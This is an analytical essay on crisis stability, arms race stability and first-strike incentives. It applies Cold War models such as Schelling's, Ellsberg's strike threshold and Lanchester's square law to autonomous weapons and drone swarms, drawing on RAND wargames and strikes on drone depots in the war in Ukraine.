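# Crisis stability, arms race stability and first-strike incentives under military autonomy

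## What do crisis stability, arms race stability and first-strike incentives mean?

Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first. Arms race stability is the degree to which one side's deployments do not set off a growing cycle of counter-deployments. American strategists developed the core of both ideas in the 1950s and early 1960s, when they feared that the Soviet Union might destroy US bombers on the ground in a surprise attack. Later analysts extended the ideas to missile defences, to tanks and aircraft in Europe and, more recently, to drones and other weapons that operate with little or no human control. They ask whether these newer forces make a government more likely to attack first in a crisis, and whether they lead rivals to arm against each other in peacetime.

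A first-strike incentive is the advantage of attacking first rather than being attacked first. It can be large even when both governments prefer peace. An air force that keeps its bombers on a few open runways may lose nearly all of the bombers if it waits for the enemy to attack, so its commanders have a reason to use them early. Strategists call this use-it-or-lose-it pressure.

### Two kinds of stability

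Much of the later writing takes its definitions from *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), which the US Office of Technology Assessment wrote for Congress during the debate over President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. The study defines crisis stability as the degree to which the characteristics of strategic forces might "reduce incentives to initiate the use of nuclear weapons" in a crisis. Arms race stability concerns the effect of planned deployments "on the scope and pace of the arms race". A deployment undermines arms race stability if the other side is likely to respond to it, and if that response is likely to lead the first side to make a still larger deployment.

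The agency was most worried about weapons that reward attacking before leaders have had time to gather reliable information and think through their options. Its remedy was to shrink the difference between the results of striking first and striking second, chiefly by deploying retaliatory forces that an enemy cannot destroy in a first strike. When the difference is smaller, a leader sees less to gain from attacking first and has less reason to fear that the other side sees a gain.

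Missiles with multiple warheads show how crisis instability and arms racing reinforce each other. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads, each of which can go to a different target. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 silos and has no missiles left. If every missile carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. This makes the missiles formidable in a first strike, but also very attractive targets if their owner waits. The Office of Technology Assessment reported a Pentagon estimate that part of the Soviet force of SS-18s, which were heavy missiles with MIRVs, could destroy more than 80 percent of US missile silos.

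Here an arms race had produced a weapon that made crises more dangerous. Crisis instability also drives arms races, because a government that fears for the survival of its forces buys more of them or different ones. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, give the nuclear submarine as an example of a weapon that such fears helped create. The submarine also shows that an arms race can produce a weapon that makes crises less dangerous, since an enemy would have to find it to destroy it in a first strike.

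Crisis stability and arms race stability can conflict. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that missile defences make the result of an attack harder to predict, which should discourage attacking in a crisis. But military planners dislike being unsure whether their own forces will work, so they ask for more weapons.

In Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), a collection of essays, the nuclear policy analyst James Acton treats crisis instability and arms race instability as one phenomenon on different timescales. A government that fears a first strike can fire its weapons within minutes or put them on alert within hours. Over months it can move existing weapons, and over years it can build new ones. In October 1969 China's defence minister, Lin Biao, put the country's nuclear forces on alert because he thought a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. In 1962 the Soviet leader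 Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly, in Acton's account, because he had learned that US officials had studied a plan for a first strike.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A war can begin even if neither side wants one. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents might attack solely because of what they expected of each other. *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, illustrates the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar (Schelling, 1980). Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Either may fire in what he regards as self-defence.

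Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko described the same trap in an April 1958 protest that Michael Gerson quotes in his chapter of Colby and Gerson. Nuclear-armed US bombers were flying over the Arctic. Gromyko pointed out that meteors and electronic disturbances appeared on Soviet radar too. If Soviet bombers took off in response to them, the two air fleets might see each other over the ice and each conclude that the other had begun a war.

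Schelling found that between two calculating players, a slight chance of attack does not grow with each round of "he thinks that I think", although one might expect it to. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. He then supposed that each side might attack for no good reason, through madness, accident or a hidden preference for war, with a probability that both sides know. If that probability is 0.2 for each side, both choose to hold fire. If it is 0.8 for one side and 0.2 for the other, both attack, because the side facing the likely aggressor strikes to protect itself, and the likely aggressor, foreseeing this, has a reason to strike as well. With these payoffs, war is certain if either side's probability is above 0.5, but if both are below 0.5, fear of attack does not make an attack any more likely.

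A gradual spiral requires another mechanism, and Schelling suggested two. One is nervousness, which makes a frightened person more likely to shoot without deciding to. The other is an imperfect warning system, which can miss a real attack or report a false one. On a fixed budget, making the system miss fewer attacks means accepting more false alarms. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will rationally make that adjustment, which also makes it more likely to launch by mistake. Its rival is then less safe and does the same. Both would be better off if they agreed to make their systems less sensitive, but the agreement would be hard to police because inspectors cannot tell from counting radars what rule officers will use to interpret the readings.

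False alarms can have absurd causes. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review* recounts one from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. A bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alarms across the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signaling that war had started. An officer caught the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

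### A model of striking and waiting

A simple calculation makes these ideas precise enough to apply to new weapons. Let F be the cost to a government of a war that it starts, S the cost of a war that the enemy starts, and p the probability that the enemy will attack. Peace costs nothing. If the government waits, it suffers S with probability p and otherwise suffers nothing:

Expected cost of waiting = p × S + (1 − p) × 0 = p × S

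Cost of striking = F

Striking looks better when F is less than p × S, or equivalently when p is greater than F/S, the strike threshold. A low threshold makes a crisis unstable because even modest suspicion of the enemy makes attacking look safer.

The table works through three cases. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real pair of countries.

| Cost of a war one starts (F) | Cost of a war the enemy starts (S) | Strike threshold (F/S) | Cheaper choice if p = 0.4 |
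|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0.6 | Wait (expected cost 40, against 60) |
| 30 | 100 | 0.3 | Strike (cost 30, against 40) |
| 90 | 100 | 0.9 | Wait (expected cost 40, against 90) |

When F is 60, a government has to think an attack more likely than not before it would strike. When F is 30, perhaps because a surprise attack would destroy most of the enemy's forces, believing there is a 31 percent chance of attack is enough. When F is 90, going first saves so little that only near-certainty would justify it. If F equals or exceeds S, a government gains nothing by striking, even when it is sure the enemy will attack. If F is negative, the government prefers war to peace, and its motive is aggression rather than fear.

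The threshold depends only on the ratio, so a new weapon that halves the losses from war no matter who starts it leaves the threshold unchanged, although it may make governments more careless about getting into crises. A weapon changes the threshold only if it affects the side that strikes first differently from the side that strikes second.

The reasoning goes back to *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) by Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the research institute RAND. He called the threshold the "critical risk" and defined it as the difference in value between no war and striking first, divided by the difference in value between no war and striking second. If the value of no war is set to zero, this fraction becomes F/S.

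Ellsberg used the fraction to criticise a proposal to place US medium-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe, which many people thought would obviously strengthen deterrence. The Soviet Union could destroy such missiles in a surprise attack, so they would add little to Soviet losses if the Soviet Union struck first (F), but a great deal if the United States did (S). If F went from 60 to 62 and S from 100 to 155, again with invented numbers, the Soviet threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. The American threshold would fall too, since the missiles would make a US first strike more effective. Ellsberg contrasted the fixed missiles with submarines and mobile missiles, which an attacker would struggle to destroy. These raise the enemy's F, and if they do not much improve their owner's ability to attack first, they push the enemy's threshold towards one.

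He also thought the margin by which waiting beats striking mattered. At a quiet moment, when p is 0.1, waiting is ahead by 80 if F is 90 but by only 20 if F is 30. A wide margin leaves room for a false alarm, a hasty subordinate or a sudden political setback.

Counting weapons is therefore a poor guide to crisis stability. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared how badly each superpower would fare by striking first and by waiting, given the forces of the day. They found no undue instability but warned that cutting numbers alone might make matters worse, because the types of weapon and how each side based them mattered more than the totals. Schelling illustrated the point with a country that needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack in which each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country owns 200, the attacker needs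 to fire a little over 200. If it owns 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it owns 800, more than 2,400. An arms race in which both sides build weapons of this sort can make a successful first strike steadily harder, though it costs both a great deal of money.

The model leaves out the strain of a real standoff, which wears out crews and machines and so lowers the threshold. It allows only two choices, striking everything or doing nothing, although Acton thinks a frightened government is more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down. It takes p as given, but each side's estimate of p depends on what it believes about the other's threshold. It also leaves out third countries, allies and what the quarrel is over.

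First-strike calculations also depend on who makes them. Acton points out that Cold War modellers concentrated on silo hardness and missile accuracy because they could measure them, and left out emotion, bad advice and misperception. The roundtable's *Introduction* goes further and calls the assumption of rational leaders untenable in light of behavioural psychology. Gerson adds that American analysts in the late 1950s had little evidence for their assumption that Soviet leaders reasoned about surprise attack as they did. Ellsberg himself claimed only that his framework was "a machine for asking useful questions". These are good reasons to distrust any particular value of F/S, but weaker reasons to ignore whether a weapon raises or lowers it, since a leader under stress still has to weigh the danger of waiting.

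### Preemptive and preventive attack

The model describes preemptive attack, which a government launches because it believes the enemy is about to strike. According to Acton, Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied on preempting an American attack, in part because Moscow was convinced that Washington meant to do the same.

A government makes a preventive attack because it expects the enemy to grow stronger and would rather fight now. Gerson quotes a CIA estimate of November 1950 that the Soviet Union might deliberately provoke a war when its relative strength peaked, which the agency expected in about 1952. Soviet leaders reasoning in that way would have compared a war in 1952 with a war some years later on worse terms. F/S leaves out this comparison because it has no term for the future. The leaders would not have needed to believe that an American attack was coming, so they could have chosen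 war even with p close to zero.

Moving aircraft into shelters, or showing an opponent that one's forces are not preparing to attack, weakens the case for preemption. But it does little to reassure a rival who accepts that no attack is planned this year and worries about the balance ten years from now.

### Conventional forces

The same arithmetic applies to conventional weapons. In 1990, NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE treaty), which sought crisis stability between conventional forces. It limited tanks, other armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, the equipment an army needs to seize territory quickly. Its preamble, which Altmann and Sauer quote, commits the parties to a stable balance at lower levels and to eliminating "the capability for launching surprise attack". Russia, which has the largest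 army in Europe, withdrew from the treaty in 2023, and the NATO members then suspended their own participation.

F and S tend to be further apart for conventional forces than for nuclear ones. Between two countries with secure nuclear arsenals, F is close to S because retaliation would ruin the attacker in any case. Conventional retaliation can rarely do that much damage. If a surprise attack can catch an air force on the ground or a fleet in port, the side that strikes first may come out far better than the side that strikes second, and the threshold can be low. But conventional surprise attacks often achieve less than their planners hoped, and a government that expects a long war after the first strike will put F much higher.

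Conventional weapons can also disturb the nuclear balance directly. Acton argued in 2013 that a full account of strategic stability had to include precise conventional weapons capable of destroying nuclear forces. The 2026 *Introduction* describes a newer version of this danger, in which AI-aided surveillance finds mobile missiles and submarines, and swarms of long-range autonomous craft help to attack them. A government might hope that its victim would hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, and that hope lowers F in the model.

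### From remote control to full autonomy

An uncrewed system is a vehicle with no people aboard. These systems differ greatly in how much they do without human control. The crew of a Reaper drone steer it from a ground station over a radio or satellite link and decide when to fire. Other aircraft control their own movement, such as the X-47B, an experimental US Navy drone that landed on an aircraft carrier and refuelled in the air without a pilot at the controls. In more autonomous systems, software can pick out targets for a person to approve, or attack them unless a human supervisor intervenes.

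Autonomous weapons are at the far end. A 2012 Pentagon directive cited by Altmann and Sauer defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". By that definition, some autonomous weapons are decades old. Guns and interceptors on warships can track and shoot down incoming missiles on their own, because people react too slowly. Altmann and Sauer prefer to call such defences "automatic", because these systems repeat set actions against a narrow class of objects, and to reserve "autonomous" for machines that hunt varied targets in open and changing surroundings. They concede that many systems fall in between.

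Removing the crew from a weapon and making it autonomous affect stability in different ways. Removing the crew from an aircraft changes what its owner loses when an enemy shoots it down, whether a person or a computer decides when the aircraft fires. Only autonomy changes who makes that decision and how long it takes. An owner can often change how autonomous a machine is by changing its software, so its appearance may reveal little about its degree of autonomy.

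A swarm is a group of uncrewed systems that coordinate with one another as they operate. In October 2016 the US Department of Defense demonstrated 103 small Perdix drones that flew in formation and made collective decisions. Coordination alone does not make a swarm an autonomous weapon, since a human commander may still choose the targets. Many swarm designs are attritable, meaning cheap enough for the owner to accept losing them in combat.

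Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to lead to an arms race and make crises less stable, and much of their argument is about speed. A remotely controlled aircraft has to send what it sees to its operator and wait for an order. An aircraft that needs no order avoids this delay, which they consider a clear tactical advantage over a remotely controlled opponent.

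## Does fighting at machine speed reward the side that strikes first?

Removing an operator's delay may win a dogfight, but it does not by itself give a government a reason to start a war. Arguments about machine speed often conflate three claims: that machines react faster than people, that faster reaction helps an attacker more than a defender, and that leaders will therefore strike earlier in a crisis. Few people dispute the first. But speed lowers the strike threshold, F/S, only if it reduces the losses from starting a war (F) relative to the losses from being attacked (S). Otherwise, it only shortens the war. Even a lower threshold leads to war only if leaders act on it.

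### The fear of losing quickly

The political scientist Michael Horowitz set out the case for worry in "When Speed Kills", a 2019 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. He focused on two features of autonomous weapons, which GovAI's summary of one of his talks, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, describes as the potential for faster operations and for less human control over battlefield choices. A government that fears losing a battle within minutes has a reason to hand decisions to its machines, since every pause for human approval helps the enemy. It also has a reason to strike first, since it may not get a second chance.

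Burgess Laird, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), describes a confrontation between the United States and Russia in which one side moves autonomous weapons into position during a crisis. The other side fears a sudden and perhaps decisive blow and has less time to decide how to respond, so it may attack "for fear of having to strike second from a greatly weakened position". In the model, this raises S. With invented numbers, if F stays at 60 while S rises from 100 to 150, the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.4.

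But a fast enemy can also raise F. If its machines would recover from a surprise attack and win anyway, attacking first helps little. With F at 135 and S at 150, the threshold is 0.9. The fear of losing quickly justifies a first strike only if the enemy's forces are dangerous when they attack but easy to destroy before they do. Some drone swarms may fit that description, depending on where their owners keep them.

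Laird also worries that machines could misread signals. A government might slow its operations to show restraint and make room for diplomacy, but weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opening could respond to the lull by pressing forward. They could also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to attack. These errors make an attack more likely (a higher p) without changing what either side gains by going first.

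Competition could push even reluctant governments to delegate fire authority to machines. In March 2016 the US deputy secretary of defense, Bob Work, said that the United States would delegate authority only for things faster than human reaction, such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he conceded, in remarks that Altmann and Sauer quote, that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly argues that, in cyber operations, fear of an adversary's AI may do more to bring AI into high-level decisions than real advances in capability. If so, governments could give up control for an advantage that nobody has demonstrated.

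Permission to fire is separate from the decision to go to war. A navy can let its ships shoot down incoming missiles automatically while its government spends a week debating whether to fight. The same cyber paper finds that operations are quick at the tactical level but much slower above it, because stakeholders have different and often unstated aims that someone has to identify and reconcile. Handing the higher-level decisions to very capable machines might not remove this delay. Faster weapons shorten a crisis only to the extent that leaders let the speed of those weapons determine how quickly they make decisions.

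### Swarms at close range

Altmann and Sauer describe the situation in which split seconds would matter most. Two swarms of autonomous weapons face each other at close quarters in a severe political crisis. If one attacks, the other has a fraction of a second to evade or shoot back before it loses the ability to do either, so software has to make the choice. The shooting could start because a sensor mistakes the glint of the sun for a rocket flame, a drone on the other side swerves unexpectedly, or something breaks. Neither military can rehearse the encounter properly, because neither will let the other practise against its software.

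Simple civilian programs have already interacted in ways their owners did not foresee. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs, each responding to the other, drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million over several weeks, until one seller stepped in. High-frequency trading played an essential part in the "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange on 6 May 2010. Automatic circuit breakers suspended trading in that case, but rival militaries have no higher authority to impose a halt. These cases are weaker evidence of how often armed swarms would do the same, because a navy has every reason to watch its weapons closely, while a bookseller loses nothing by leaving an absurd price up for a fortnight.

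During the Cold War, people had time to catch mistakes. American and Soviet warning systems reported attacks that turned out to be sunlight reflected off clouds or a training tape loaded by accident. Ballistic missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and bombers hours, so officers could check again.

Whether people would have such time with swarms depends heavily on distance. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 500 metres in ten seconds and 100 kilometres in a little over half an hour. Two governments that kept their swarms well apart would give their officers about as much warning as Cold War missile crews had. Faster missiles, or drones already hidden near their targets, would reduce that warning.

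Where the swarms are close together, each side has to decide in advance how much evidence of an attack its software needs before it fires. This is Schelling's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Since neither government knows how much evidence the other requires, each has to add the chance of a software error to its estimate of p. The effect on the threshold is smaller than the phrase "use it or lose it" implies, because losing one forward swarm does not mean losing the war, and raises S only as far as that swarm matters to the result. The mechanism also requires both sides to have such forces, and Altmann and Sauer do not expect it to operate against an opponent without autonomous weapons.

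### Speed in defence

An attacker can plan for months and choose when to strike, while the defender has to respond in whatever time is left. Since it is mostly the defender who is short of time, faster reactions mostly help the defender, and militaries have long bought automated systems to provide them. A 2020 analysis from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, cites active protection systems, which detect a rocket fired at an armoured vehicle and try to intercept it. The Aegis missile defences on warships do a similar job at longer range.

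If automated interceptors blunt an opening salvo, the attacker gains less from surprise and the victim suffers less. If F rises from 60 to 75 and S falls from 100 to 90, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.83. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation analysis also rates the risk of escalation from such defences as relatively low when a human supervisor can intervene, although a system that misidentified its target could shoot down an airliner.

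Attackers can use the same computing power to coordinate. Military planners see saturation attacks, which send more weapons at once than the defences can handle, as an important way to beat automatic systems. Laird reports that US planners expect swarms to synchronise an attack or a defence faster than an enemy can respond. When both sides have fast machines, the result may depend less on reaction time than on how many interceptors the defender has and how many drones the attacker can send. The claim that speed favours the attacker is therefore unproven as a general rule, and is most plausible where the forces are close together and the defender has few interceptors.

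Automated defences might steady a crisis by making the consequences of an attack certain. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a crewed rival fleet approaching a naval blockade of autonomous vessels that attack any foreign craft within a set distance. If the weapons work predictably and the rival knows this, the rival alone chooses whether there will be a fight, and it knows what will happen if it comes too close. Sacks considers this the most stable arrangement. If the weapons are unreliable but the rival believes they work, the defender is bluffing. If they are reliable but the rival doubts it, the rival has to guess what they will do. If they are unreliable and the rival doubts them, neither side knows what will happen when the fleet comes within range.

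Meeting both conditions would be hard. Combat often involves situations in which engineers have not tested a weapon, and governments keep their software secret, which makes it difficult to convince a rival that the software works. A blockade of this kind also gives up a human captain's ability to let a ship go if it has strayed across the line by mistake.

Reluctance to give up that discretion is another reason to doubt that faster weapons will lead to earlier attacks. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, judged machine learning too easy to fool for tasks as dangerous as nuclear operations and expected risk-averse bureaucracies to adopt it late. Their technical judgment was about the software of 2019, but bureaucratic caution does not depend on how good the software is. Officers also fear that fast autonomous weapons will destroy their own side's forces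 before anyone can stop them, and Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that this fear is an incentive to keep people in the chain of decisions. In 2023 Sacks found both the American and Chinese governments hesitant to field fully autonomous lethal weapons, though he thought new technology might change that.

The reluctance is likely to be weakest among governments that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear first strike, which Horowitz and colleagues expect to be the most willing to accept risky automation. Their reluctance would do the most good because they already see waiting as dangerous, which lowers their threshold for striking first in a crisis. Automating would add a greater chance of firing by accident.

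### What happened in RAND's wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues, reports the results of a wargame about a crisis of this kind. The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the lead author, explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if the participants make decisions at that speed. Players could choose how autonomous to make their weapons, and they changed the settings to signal resolve.

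The Sasakawa Peace Foundation analysis recounts the moves. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japanese and American ships then exercised around the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences fully autonomous, and China only watched. China then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, as its AI had directed. The Americans could not see the point of the blockade, and it failed.

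China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt its submarines, it shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths, which Wong recalled "really raised the temperature". China then fired missiles at both fleets, damaging them and causing further casualties, and declared victory when they withdrew out of range. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

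RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, in which one side does something deliberately without realising that the other will regard it as an escalation. The team also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation account, RAND thought escalation was least likely when people make the decisions and machines take the losses, as was largely true of the allies. It thought the danger was greatest when machines decide and people are exposed, which was closer to China's position. However, the allies' caution left China to choose when to escalate.

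These moves are better evidence of confusion than of a first-strike incentive. In the published account, neither side attacks out of a belief that the other is about to. The exercise around the Senkakus, with fully autonomous defences operating near a rival, came closest to the encounter that Altmann and Sauer fear, and no one fired. Much of the trouble came from a blockade whose purpose the Americans could not understand and from China's readiness to shoot at uncrewed machines. Both can draw governments into a war without making it more advantageous to start one.

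A single game also cannot establish what caused its result. Other players might have chosen differently, and the researchers had no matching game with slower weapons for comparison. An article in War on the Rocks on experimental wargames argues that designers need to run such control games alongside those that introduce a new factor. RAND described its study as exploratory and recommended further games. Laird co-wrote that study, so his essay and the wargame do not independently support each other. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis games as a randomised trial in early 2023 for *Algorithmic Stability*, but it varied what players knew about a rival's AI. Speed has yet to be tested in the same way.

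### How rarely wars begin by preemption

Preemptive wars, which a state starts mainly because it fears being attacked first, appear to be rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found three among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

Even the First World War is a doubtful case. Railways let armies mobilise quickly in 1914, and an older school of historians held that rigid mobilisation timetables had pushed governments into a war they did not want. Gavin, in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, notes that later scholarship has challenged this view. Support is also uneven for the broader idea that wars are more likely when attackers have the advantage. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, a 1997 draft, James Fearon calls the evidence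 from Europe "decidedly mixed".

A bargaining model helps explain why preemptive wars are so rare. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each of them, each would win a war half the time, and fighting would cost each of them 20. Each expects 30 from a war (half of 100, minus 20), so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 30. If striking first raises the chance of winning to 60 percent, each can expect 40 from a surprise attack, and only divisions that give each state between 40 and 60 will satisfy both. Above 70 percent, no division will. The advantage of surprise therefore has to be large enough to outweigh the costs of war, which Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, an introduction to the theory, describes as uncommon. It adds that smaller advantages still shrink the range of possible deals, which contributes to other kinds of war. Reiter's count would miss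 that effect, because it would record a war over territory as just that, even if the two sides might have settled had surprise been worth less.

Reiter's explanation is largely political. A government that attacks first looks like the aggressor and may lose the support of its allies. In 1967 Israel struck first and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack but decided against a preemptive air strike, mainly because they feared losing American help.

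That restraint should carry over to machine-speed forces, since an ally's anger does not depend on how quickly the weapons react. The rest of the record is weaker evidence about such forces. Three out of 67 is a share of wars, not a measure of how often leaders with a large first-strike advantage held back. Most of the armies in the count also took days or weeks to mobilise. Nuclear missiles are the nearest precedent for forces that a government could lose in minutes. They have never led to a preemptive war, but the superpowers had submarines that could retaliate even if the missiles on land were destroyed, a reserve that conventional drone forces may lack.

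Reiter counted decisions by governments, so his figures have little bearing on a fight that two swarms start by mistake. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, although accidents have often raised tensions between states. A clash between machines would still become a war only if leaders escalated it. They would need to judge, perhaps with their forces under fire, whether an order or a software fault caused the first shots.

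## When are drone swarms worth destroying before they are used?

A thousand drones in flight are separate targets, but before launch they may all be in one warehouse, where a few missiles could destroy them. Better software makes a swarm more dangerous in the air but doesn't protect it on the ground. A rival's incentive to attack early therefore depends heavily on where the owner keeps the drones and how quickly they can take off.

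### One depot or a hundred

Missiles with ten warheads pose a similar problem, since an attacker can destroy five warheads for each one it uses. The ratio can be far better for an attacker striking a drone depot. Suppose it needs four missiles to be sure of destroying a depot. If the owner keeps 1,000 drones in one depot, each missile destroys 250 drones. If the owner keeps ten drones at each of 100 sites, the attacker needs 400 missiles, and each destroys an average of 2.5 drones, which may well cost less than the missile. The attacker also has to find the sites. If it finds 60 and destroys 80 percent of those, 520 drones survive.

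Concentrating drones in one place can lower the strike threshold for both sides. Suppose two rivals each start with F at 60 and S at 100, which gives each a threshold of 0.6. If one puts its drones in a single depot, the other can destroy them in a surprise attack, so the attacker's F might fall to 40 and its threshold to 0.4. The owner would lose the drones by waiting, so its S might rise to 130, which lowers its own threshold to 0.46. This use-it-or-lose-it pressure also reinforces itself, because a rival that knows the owner is under pressure to launch has to raise its estimate of p.

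Slow launching adds to the pressure to launch early. A missile crew that sees an attack coming can launch within minutes, but a drone base may need hours. By the end of August 2026, Russia had 23 launchers for several types of Geran attack drone at its Tsimbulova base, about 175 to 180 kilometres from Ukraine, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Forces Strike Launcher and UAV Depot* (2026). If each launcher launched a drone every ten minutes, 1,000 drones would take more than seven hours to leave. The owner of such a base cannot wait until it detects incoming missiles, so it must either launch on suspicion or risk losing most of its drones. The analysis project Re:Russia also found in 2026 that the number of launch sites, as well as factory output, limited the size of Russian drone attacks.

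Both armies in the war in Ukraine attack drone stores. On 30 August 2026 Ukraine hit a storage building and one of the launchers at Tsimbulova. Earlier that month it struck 18 drone warehouses at a single Russian air base, according to the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi's *Defense Forces Struck Niobium Radar Station and 18 UAV Storage Facilities* (2026). In October the Russian defence ministry said that its forces had hit a store of long- and medium-range drones in the Kharkiv region, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Ukrainian Military-Industrial Complex and Drone Storage Facility* (2026). The Geran drones in a raid may not coordinate with one another, so they may not be a swarm in the strict sense, but a warehouse full of them is just as vulnerable. The strike on the 18 warehouses also suggests that dividing drones among buildings on one base gives limited protection,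 because an attacker that can reach one building can probably reach the rest.

These strikes are good evidence that armies can find and reach drone stores. But because they all took place in a war that was already years old, they aren't evidence that a government would start a war to attack them.

The temptation to strike first also depends on how many drones the other side has in storage. Jensen and Atalan, in *Russia's Massed Strikes*, found that in 2025 Russia fired an average of nearly 370 drones and missiles in each salvo, about once every eight days. A force that saves up drones for large raids would lose the most if it were attacked just before a launch. The loss would matter less if the force could replace the drones quickly. Ukraine may be able to do so, since the Australian Army Research Centre counts more than 500 companies making small attack drones there in 2025.

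### What an opening strike can change

Destroying a tenth of an enemy's drones may be more than a minor success, depending on how the rest would fight. The best-known way to estimate the effect is the square law, developed by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester around the time of the First World War. In a fight where everyone can aim at everyone else, a larger force fires more shots, and each of its members is less likely to be the enemy's next target. A force twice as large is therefore four times as powerful, as *Drones and the Changing Character of War* explains, whereas in earlier forms of combat it was only twice as powerful.

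Let A and B be the number of aircraft on each side, and let a and b be the rates at which a single aircraft on each side shoots down enemies. Side A then loses aircraft at a rate of b × B, and side B at a rate of a × A. As the battle goes on, these losses reduce a × A² and b × B² by equal amounts, so the difference between the two stays constant:

a × A² − b × B² = constant

If the difference is positive at the start, side A will still have aircraft when side B has none.

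*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Burdette and colleagues (2026), uses the law to argue that AI makes quantity more valuable relative to quality. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report gives an example in which 950 cheap autonomous aircraft fight 300 that are nine times as lethal. The cheap force has a strength of 950², or 902,500, and the elite force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. The cheap force wins with about 304 aircraft left, the square root of the difference.

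The factor of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, three Mustangs for every Me 262 would have cancelled that advantage. RAND's analysts suspect that nine to one is about as large an edge in quality as any air force can hope for against a sophisticated opponent.

In RAND's example, both sides fight with their full forces. The same arithmetic gives a very different result if one side loses a tenth of its aircraft on the ground.

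| Opening strike | Cheap aircraft in the battle | Elite aircraft in the battle | Winner | Winner's aircraft left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 300 | Cheap force | 304 |
| Elite side destroys 10% of the cheap force | 855 | 300 | Elite force | 94 |
| Cheap side destroys 10% of the elite force | 950 | 270 | Cheap force | 496 |

The owner of the elite force has the most to gain by attacking first, because destroying 95 parked aircraft turns total defeat into victory. Even 51 would be enough, since the two forces are equal when the cheap one has 900 aircraft. The owner of the cheap force expects to win a battle that starts without a surprise attack, so it has less to gain by attacking first. But if it waits, a surprise attack could turn its expected victory into defeat.

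The result is this fragile because the forces RAND compares are almost evenly matched. To win, the elite side has to bring the swarm below 900, which would mean destroying a quarter of a swarm of 1,200 or half of a swarm of 1,800. Drones could be cheap enough for their owner to afford these larger swarms. ScienceBlog reports RAND's estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, the money for 300 elite aircraft buys 1,410 cheap ones, and an attacker would have to destroy 36 percent of them before the battle. An owner can therefore get some protection against a first strike by buying more drones than it needs to win, although its rival may not recognize that the extra drones are meant as protection.

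By the same arithmetic, spreading the drones out can weaken their attack. If the 950 aircraft arrive in two separate waves of 475, the elite force defeats each in turn and ends with 200 aircraft. Drones stored in one depot can take off together, unless they are destroyed on the ground first, but drones stored at a hundred sites have to assemble in the air before they fight, which takes good timing and usually working communications.

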